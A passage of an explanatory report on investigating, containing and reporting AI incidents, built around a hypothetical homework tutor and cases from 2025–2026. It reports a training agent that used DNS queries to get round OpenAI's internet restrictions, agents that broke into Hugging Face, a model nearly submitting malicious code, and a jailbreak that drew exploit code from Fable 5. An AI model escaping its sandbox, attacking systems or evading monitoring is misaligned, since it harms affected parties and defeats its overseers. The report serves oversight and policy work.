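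If the new prompt instead failed often with both models, the prompt would be the likely cause. If the new model failed often with both prompts, the likely cause would be the model. Frequent failures in all four combinations would suggest an older weakness or a problem in a shared part, such as a textbook search that returns a dangerous page. If the tutor never failed, the replay would probably be missing something from the original event, such as earlier messages or a faulty server.

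The firm would have learned very little from replaying each combination once. At these rates, there is a 72% chance that all four answers would be safe, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the parent had misread the reply. A single failure would also be weak evidence, because even the old prompt with the old model sometimes fails.

The firm can test filters and tools the same way, changing one while holding the rest fixed. But it can run the full comparison only while the host still offers the old model. A firm that runs an open-weight model can keep both versions and also test its own servers.

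Agents are harder to replay because each action changes what happens next. Investigators can instead restart the agent from a saved point. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes using this approach to investigate a July 2026 security incident involving the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The investigators cut off the record just before the model submitted malicious code to a software project. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns to see whether it would call off the attack, and averaged the results over random selections of edits. Such a test can identify information that changes a model's behaviour, but the model may act differently outside a simulation.

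### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

The layer at fault may be one that the application provider cannot inspect. In August and September 2025, some replies from Anthropic's Claude models got worse because of three faults in the infrastructure that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what happened and how exposure differed between Anthropic's own service and the cloud hosts:

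| Fault | What went wrong | Anthropic's own service | Cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A wrong setting produced out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |
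| Compiler bug, from 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing each piece of text exposed an older fault that could discard the likeliest choice | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Unaffected |

Because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms, users' reports seemed to contradict one another. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again, so one person could keep getting poor replies while a colleague noticed nothing.

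The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy protections then slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Those protections are worth keeping, particularly for a product that children use. The tutor's complaint form could reduce the problem by asking the pupil or parent for permission to share the conversation.

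The tutor firm's four-way replay would have been a poor test for the routing error. Even at the error's peak on Bedrock, there was only about a 30% chance that any of 200 independent requests would reach a wrong server. On Anthropic's own service, sticky routing could have sent a whole batch to the same server, making the error look much rarer or much more common than it was. A firm that suspects the servers should spread its replays across sessions, times of day and, if possible, hosts. If the same model fails on only one host, that host's servers and settings are the most likely causes.

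Anthropic faced similar complaints in spring 2026, but this time the cause was in the application. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes that affected the programming tool Claude Code and two related products. The API, which customers use to call the models directly, was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code used by default. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which worsened the code Claude wrote.

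The changes again affected different users at different times. Engineers could not reproduce the memory bug at first because of two unrelated experiments, and they took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. They identified the harmful instruction through ablation, removing one part at a time and measuring the difference. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, although several weeks of earlier testing had found no problem.

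### The Grok posts and companies' own accounts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both trained the model and ran the bot. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI, which blamed an update to software upstream of the bot and said the update was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours.

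xAI attributed the incident to the instructions given to its model, unlike Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the systems that ran its models. xAI used ablation to find the responsible lines, and Willison (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

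Musk's own comments suggested other causes. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. He may have meant Grok's general tendencies rather than the posts of 8 July.

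Both explanations could also be partly right. Removing the lines can show that this model misbehaved only when they were present, but not that another model would have behaved as badly with the same lines. To rule out an interaction like the tutor's, xAI would have had to test the instructions on a second model. Outsiders could not repeat the original event because xAI held the old software and the logs. xAI said it was publishing Grok's new system prompt, which lets people read the current instructions but not check what happened on 8 July.

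Anthropic and xAI were each explaining their own failures. Anthropic's 2025 account is more persuasive because the company gave error rates and admitted what engineers could not reproduce, but it still chose which records to examine and what to publish. A finding is independent only if someone outside the company chooses the questions, inspects the logs and reruns the tests. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases lack the necessary records, while developers hold those records but have little incentive to share everything they find. They recommend secure access programmes that would let investigators work with the exact model version involved.

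Customers can sometimes check part of a company's explanation of an incident against their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation alongside an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, though some of the audit's claims have not been independently confirmed. The tutor firm could use its own logs to show that answers changed on a particular day, but it would still need the host's records to learn whether the host had changed the model, a filter or a server.

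## Containing an incident in a live service

Containment limits harm before anyone has removed the cause, and it often begins while investigators are still copying logs. The tutor firm does not have to know why the tutor explained how to make a toxic gas before stopping it from doing so again. The firm has to choose a measure broad enough to stop the harm while cutting off as few innocent people as possible from the service.

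### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a set of such measures when there was little public work on what to do after a dangerous model had reached customers. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after release. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but most of its measures also suit smaller incidents. It sorts them into five groups:

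- restrictions on users, such as blocking an account or serving only approved customers;
- limits on access, such as a maximum number of requests an hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering replies or ending customers' ability to fine-tune the model;
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from outside tools;
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing a version to destroying the model.

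The paper also divides the work into four stages. In preparation, the developer decides what will trigger each correction and who may order it. In monitoring, it gathers evidence of whether a correction is needed. In execution, it applies the correction, tells customers and authorities, and helps dependent services move to a fallback. Follow-up covers repair, a safe return to service and a review of what went wrong.

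A company can exempt some customers from a correction. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which lets agents that used to stall after a few minutes run without a break. Someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services.

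Current guidance contains much of this. CoSAI's incident response framework lists disabling tools, returning to an earlier model, slowing or blocking requests, tightening filters and adding human review. It also tells companies to check performance and safety before they restore a service. Both documents build on older computer security guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the resemblance does not prove direct influence. There has been less progress on the industry-wide standard that O'Brien and colleagues recommended for using these measures. Nearly three years later, Anthropic found no agreement even on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak.

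The next table applies the measures to a hosted model. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the company built the control before the incident.

| Measure | Who can apply it | How fast | What it stops | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an end user | Application provider; host, if it receives identifiers | Minutes | Misconduct from that account | Anyone wrongly flagged |
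| Limit requests | Application provider; host | Minutes | Misuse that needs volume, such as spam | Heavy users |
| Turn off a tool or subject | Application provider; host for tools it runs | Minutes | Harm that depends on that tool or subject | Everyone who uses it |
| Tighten a filter | Whichever company runs the filter | Minutes for a new setting; days or weeks for a newly trained filter | Requests or replies the filter recognises | People with similar but harmless requests |
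| Forbid a use | Developer or host, through its terms | Hours to announce; longer to enforce | Risky uses by customers who obey | Customers with safe products of the same type |
| Suspend an application | Host | Minutes | Harm through that application | All its other end users |
| Return to an earlier model | Application provider for its own product; host or developer for everyone | Minutes to hours | Faults that are new in the latest version | Anyone who relied on the improvements |
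| Withdraw the model | Developer; host for its own customers | Minutes to hours | All use through the companies' servers | Every application that depends on the model |

A measure that can be applied quickly may still fail to contain the incident. A limit of twenty questions an hour would hamper a spammer but would not protect a pupil who could be hurt by a single dangerous answer. Returning to an earlier model does not help if that model has the same fault.

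### Widening the response

Suppose the tutor's filter flags an account because its user has asked nine times, in different words, how to make a toxic gas. The employee on duty reads the exchanges and blocks the account. The employee should not need anyone's permission to do this, because only one person loses access and the firm can restore it the next day if the employee was wrong.

An hour later, pupils at three other schools get the instructions by mentioning a safety poster. Blocking individual accounts cannot contain the incident because the phrase works for anyone who types it. The employee turns off chemistry for all users, then phones a manager. The firm also sends the host the phrase and the times of the requests that used it.

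By seven o'clock the host has found that the same phrase works in a cookery application and a cleaning-advice service. The host's security lead now has grounds to order a temporary filter for all customers, although it will block some legitimate questions about laboratory safety. If the requests had all come through one application whose owner was encouraging them, the host could have suspended only that application.

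At nine o'clock the developer gets the dangerous answer from the model without any application prompt, so the fault could appear in every application that uses the model. Small changes to the phrase also get past the host's filter. The developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after a faulty GPT-4o update in 2025. If the earlier versions fail too, and no filter reliably blocks the answer, the developer may have to withdraw the model. A senior executive should make that decision, because some customers may depend on the model for more important work than homework.

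The response widened each time because new evidence showed that the problem extended beyond what the previous measure covered. Companies do not have to take these steps in order. If the first report had been that a pupil was in hospital, the tutor firm should have turned off chemistry before it looked at anyone's account. Companies also should not leave a wide measure in place by default. Once the host's filter works, the tutor firm can test chemistry again and reopen it.

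Standard terms usually let the host suspend a customer, but a contract between companies does not establish who inside each company may order containment measures. Under CoSAI's framework, organisations should define that authority, and the thresholds for using it, in advance. Whoever is on duty can be allowed to take small, reversible measures. For larger ones, the company needs to name both an executive and a deputy, since the executive may be unavailable when an incident happens.

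O'Brien and colleagues would let software apply some restrictions automatically, because a failure may happen too fast for people to respond or because people might hesitate to act when a threshold they had agreed to is crossed. People would still need a manual control for problems the automatic one missed.

### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI adopted a rule for handling security alerts. Alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to its safety, security and research teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that these teams must pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

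Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop. An application provider could adopt it, but only for alerts that have already passed a second check. Most of a misuse filter's raw alarms are false, so a service that paused for each unexplained one would rarely be available.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent used the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, to pass questions to a public chatbot. After a test question succeeded, the agent sent 18 more.

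OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the limit in the August rule.

OpenAI then extended the stop from that run to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Beijing Business Today reported that the pause covered only internal research and that ChatGPT and the public API continued as normal, so a tutor running on OpenAI's models would have kept working. OpenAI's wording alone does not make clear that customers' agents were unaffected.

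The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and internal inference on 1 October. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October. It had said earlier that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

OpenAI had decided to restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its defences. It assigned teams of AI agents to try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before training resumed. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research,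 had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and had not verified the company's fixes.

This was separate from OpenAI's summer pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Both decisions delayed the company's own research. Withdrawing a model from sale also disrupts customers, who have no say in the decision.

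### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers experienced such a disruption in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, neither model was available.

Anthropic received a US government export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably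 check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

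Customers learned on the day of the order that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable and that Anthropic's other models were not affected. Anthropic apologised, called the order a probable misunderstanding and promised more details within 24 hours, but gave no date for the models' return. It described the evidence it had reviewed as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and did not mention the exploit code that appears in its later account. First statements are often incomplete, and customers should allow for that when deciding whether to wait or move to another model.

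Access came back in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platform and applications |
| After 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible" |

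The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The first step resembled the approved-customer list that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, except that the government approved the customers.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained and which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would stop more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make defensive security work harder.

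The testing group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's score for finding and fixing faults in code had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and blamed the frequent switches to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. They are too weak to show how much worse the model became, but they give application providers a good reason to rerun their own tests when a model comes back.

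The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker could have used another product on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government's letter contained no evidence against it. The government may also have worried that the same trick would give users access to more dangerous abilities, which nobody could rule out in an afternoon.

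Anthropic drew a more general lesson about severity. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four criteria:

- how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond what existing tools already offer;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little skill and effort an attack needs;
- how easily other people can find or learn the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A published scale would let governments and companies debate something other than whether a jailbreak exists, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. However, people outside the companies would need to do some of the scoring, because a low score spares the developer an expensive shutdown.

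### Preparing an application to lose its model

The Fable 5 order took effect without notice on a Friday evening, so application providers that had not already prepared could only apologise to their customers.

The simplest preparation is a reduced service that works without the missing part. The provider of an AI tutor could switch off chemistry, stop the tutor's access to school records or display worked examples that teachers have already checked. Each feature needs its own switch, which must also apply to conversations that are already open. Otherwise a pupil in the middle of a session may keep the old settings for hours.

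If the whole model becomes unavailable, the firm needs a fallback model, but a fallback can easily fail along with the original. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic suspended the model on the cloud services as well, so a second host for the same model would not have helped. Mythos 5 became unavailable under the same order. Opus 4.8 stayed available, but a fallback from another developer would also cover an order or an outage that affected all of Anthropic's models.

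Pinning a model version offers more limited protection. The tutor firm can keep using a fixed release while others move to a new one, and can return to it if an upgrade goes badly. But pinning works only while the host still runs that release, and it may not cover the filters around the model, which the host can change separately.

The firm should test the fallback's safety with the application prompt, filters and tools that it will use. As in the replay example, a prompt that rarely fails with one model may fail often with another, so a firm that switches models in a hurry could expose pupils to a dangerous tutor. The tests should include ordinary homework, known harmful requests and distressed messages from pupils, and should confirm that tool calls still work. An older model may be cheaper and more familiar but lack safeguards that its successor gained. The firm has to repeat the tests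 whenever the prompt or the fallback changes, because the earlier results were for a different setup.

Some services should fall back to people. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving safety-critical customers priority when a model is withdrawn and moving them to a weaker system, a human operator or both. If a pupil in danger messages the tutor, the message should reach a person whether or not any model is running.

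The companies also need emergency contacts for each other who can be reached on a Friday evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) raises the question of whether application providers may need controls based on their users' nationality, which few had considered. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving some of its customers, but they would require companies to collect sensitive information from millions of people, which seems hard to justify for a homework tutor.

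CoSAI recommends exercises in which staff talk through an imagined incident or attack the system with hostile prompts. A useful drill for the tutor firm would also include turning something off. One evening, without warning the employee on duty, the manager could report a dangerous answer in a test copy of the tutor and measure how long it takes until the copy stops giving it. During the drill, staff should also call the host and switch to the fallback. The automatic stop in OpenAI's September run failed when staff needed it, and a drill is a much safer way to discover such a fault.

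### When to withdraw a model early

Waiting for certainty before acting can let an incident get worse. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. O'Brien and colleagues point to nuclear power stations and stock exchanges, which shut down quickly to keep a fault from becoming a catastrophe.

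A rough calculation helps a firm decide whether to take a small containment measure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tutor has a dangerous flaw that would give 30 pupils an hour instructions for making the gas, and the firm needs four hours to find out. Waiting would lead to 12 dangerous answers on average. Turning off chemistry would deprive perhaps 2,000 pupils of help for one evening. Most parents would want it turned off, even though the alarm will be false nine times out of ten.

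The same reasoning is much harder to apply to a whole model, because the developer does not know everything its customers use it for. Shutting the model down may disable a homework tutor or part of an ambulance dispatch system. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage. It can also drive customers to less careful competitors, and the researchers suggest that regulators or industry standards may have to reduce this disadvantage for cautious developers.

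Early withdrawal used to be less disruptive. The paper cites two chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which their makers withdrew after 16 hours and three days respectively, when few other products depended on them. Fable 5 also lasted three days, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Developers that sell a new model through several clouds on its first day have much less time to withdraw it without disrupting anyone.

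Companies also disagree about how much proof to require before acting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule calls for a pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. OpenAI's default is better suited to training runs and single features, which a company can restart without much harm to others. Requiring confirmation makes more sense for a model with millions of users, provided narrower restrictions take effect in the meantime.

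Full withdrawal is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe, narrower measures have failed or cannot work in time, and attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. In O'Brien and colleagues' second imagined case, attackers keep getting past a model's filters and obtain instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The company considers serving only approved customers but concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model. The known evidence against Fable 5 was much weaker. Whoever orders a withdrawal should state what would end it and when they will review it, as OpenAI did with its conditions in September and the Commerce Department apparently did not in its letter.

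### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model because every request passes through a server that the developer or its host controls. Downloaded weights run on someone else's computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop their use by suspending an account or cutting a connection. A developer could add a remote off switch to the software it supplies with the weights, but anyone with the files could run them with different software.

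People can rename a model's files, fine-tune the model and pass it on, so a warning about the original may not mention the name an application provider uses for its copy. A licence can forbid further use, but enforcing it requires finding the user. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their plan because developers could not enforce most of the restrictions. They advise developers of the most advanced models to keep control over access and to take care when partners hold the weights.

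Some containment is still possible. The developer can stop offering the files and ask other download sites to do the same. Cloud hosts can withdraw the copies they run for customers, which may protect many people who would never install a model themselves. An application provider with its own copy can apply almost every measure in the table to its own product, but only after it learns of the problem.

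The inability to recall downloaded weights also helps honest application providers. If the tutor had run on downloaded weights in June 2026, an order to the model's developer could not have switched it off overnight. A downloaded model could serve as a fallback for a hosted one if the firm can afford to run it and has tested it with children's questions.

Copies of a model that nobody can recall can also endanger hosted models. In the rabies case, the attackers develop their prompts using the leaked weights of another company's model. The company under attack can withdraw its own model but not the leaked one. Before restoring service, it obtains a copy of the leaked weights to train its detection systems against the new attacks. This protects the hosted model, but anyone who already has the leaked weights can keep using them.

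## Reporting incidents to authorities

The legal time limit for reporting an incident may start before the tutor firm and its host have contained it. These limits range from 24 hours to 15 days. Most apply only to the developers of the most capable models, so the company that first hears of an injury often has no duty under AI law to report it to anyone.

### Who must report, and how quickly

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
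|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
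| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 at the earliest) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident involving the system | Provider or, in some cases, deployer learns of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some systems |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
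| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Same definition as California's | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | State oversight office |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A market surveillance authority is a national body that enforces product rules. California defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the act in December 2025. Illinois has a further measure, SB 315, whose terms may differ from California's and whose text and status may have changed.

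Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition covers far fewer events. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four categories:

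- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

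Under California's SB 53, only the fourth category of incident doesn't require actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but later replaced its definition with California's.

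Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily and which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. A developer that has not signed must still report, but it can argue about how long a delay is "undue". Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

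A developer that follows the Code reports in stages, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the developer's response and any advice to the authorities. The developer must also record what it does not yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that adds a root-cause analysis. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

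### Article 73 after the Omnibus

Article 73 matters most to application providers because it makes the company behind the finished system responsible for reporting. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, has postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Model developers' duties, including reporting, stay on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

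The Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, which has caused some confusion. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Formally, the reporting duty therefore began on 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gave that date in September.

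The duty probably doesn't apply to anyone yet. It covers providers of high-risk systems, and the rules the Omnibus postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 111 also supports this reading, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards or public authorities are meant to use them. This reading is an inference from the text, not an official ruling, so a cautious provider might report a death anyway.

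The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company will usually report to the AI Office if it develops both the model and the high-risk system, or if its system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A tutor firm that uses another company's model would still report to the national authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days.

### The unfinished guidance

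The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft eight weeks late, on 26 September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's page still had only the draft as of 30 May 2026, so companies should treat its details as provisional unless a later version has appeared. The draft does not cover Article 55 reports, for which the Commission published a separate template in November 2025.

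According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft includes harm that a system causes indirectly, through a person's decision, as when a wrong analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm from a pupil mixing chemicals on the tutor's advice would seem to fit. Serious harm to health includes harm that requires hospital treatment and serious psychological conditions. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and affect many people, and damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

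A school that identified a serious incident would have to inform the provider and the authorities within 24 hours. If it could not reach the provider, it would take over the provider's duties.

One rule in Article 73 could conflict with containment. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could distort later findings about the cause. The draft's examples include reconfiguring the components involved and modifying log files. Read strictly, the rule would require the tutor firm to leave a dangerous application prompt in place until it had contacted the authority. But the Act allows an incomplete first report, so the firm can switch off chemistry, save a copy of everything, send a short notice the same evening and then rewrite the prompt.

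The draft is weaker on harm that builds up gradually or involves several systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes each incident has one system, one event and one cause. They argue that GTG-1002's espionage campaign, which involved many innocent-looking tasks, would not clearly have been reportable. They also object that users, researchers and civil society groups have no way to report incidents. The espionage example shows a gap in Article 73 more than in the Act as a whole, since a developer might have had to report the campaign under Article 55 as a serious cybersecurity breach.

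### The Commission's first information requests

The Commission can also request information without waiting for a report. On 29 August 2026, four weeks after the Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq (2026) describes two sets, one of which covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

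The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. That set concerned copyright and transparency, so it had little to do with incidents.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

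The questions about monitoring could help make incident reporting work. A developer that rarely looks for incidents will have few to report, and a regulator that only counts reports might mistake this for a good safety record. However, the requests are preliminary and do not show that any recipient broke the law.

### One death under four laws

Suppose a pupil in Germany dies on Monday 1 February 2027 after inhaling a toxic gas while following the homework tutor's advice. The school phones the tutor firm on Tuesday. That evening, the firm finds the dangerous answer in its logs. The model poses systemic risk under the AI Act, and its developer is a Californian company that has signed the Code of Practice.

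| Rule | Must anyone report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Yes, the developer | Its model may have contributed to a death |
| Article 73 | Probably not | The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and a tutor that only helps with homework may never be high-risk |
| SB 53 | No | A single death caused by a homework answer fits none of the four categories |
| RAISE Act | No | It uses California's definition |

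The tutor firm knows about the death, but only the developer has a duty to report it under these laws. The developer must report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. If the tutor firm phones the developer on Tuesday evening, the report is due by 12 February. If the firm waits until Friday, the deadline moves to 15 February, and if it waits two weeks, to 26 February. No AI reporting rule penalises the firm for the delay, so the contract between the companies should require it to tell the developer about a death within hours.

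The developer must report the incident once it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even if it has no proof. To write the initial report, it needs to know from the tutor firm when the conversation took place, what the pupil asked, what the tutor answered and what happened next. It also needs the application prompt, and the request's identifier if the two companies share one. The AI Office does not need the pupil's full history with the tutor.

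In return, the tutor firm needs to know which model version and filters handled the request and whether other applications have produced the same answer. It will also want to see what the developer tells the AI Office, since the developer might blame the application prompt. The developer does not have to agree, but both reports and any later court cases will be easier to understand if the companies at least use the same timeline.

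If the same death happened in February 2028, Article 73 might also apply. This would be the case if, in January, the tutor firm had launched a new version that also assessed pupils' progress and adjusted their lessons to it. Evaluating learning outcomes is a high-risk use, so the firm would have to report to the German authority within ten days of learning about the death. The developer would still have to report separately to the AI Office. If the German authority could not finish its investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office would have 30 days to supply any information it considered relevant.

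If the tutor ran on a smaller model without systemic risk, Article 55 would not apply, and in 2027 none of the four laws would require any company to report the death. If the firm ran downloaded weights of a model with systemic risk, the developer would still have the same duty but might not learn of the death unless someone told it.

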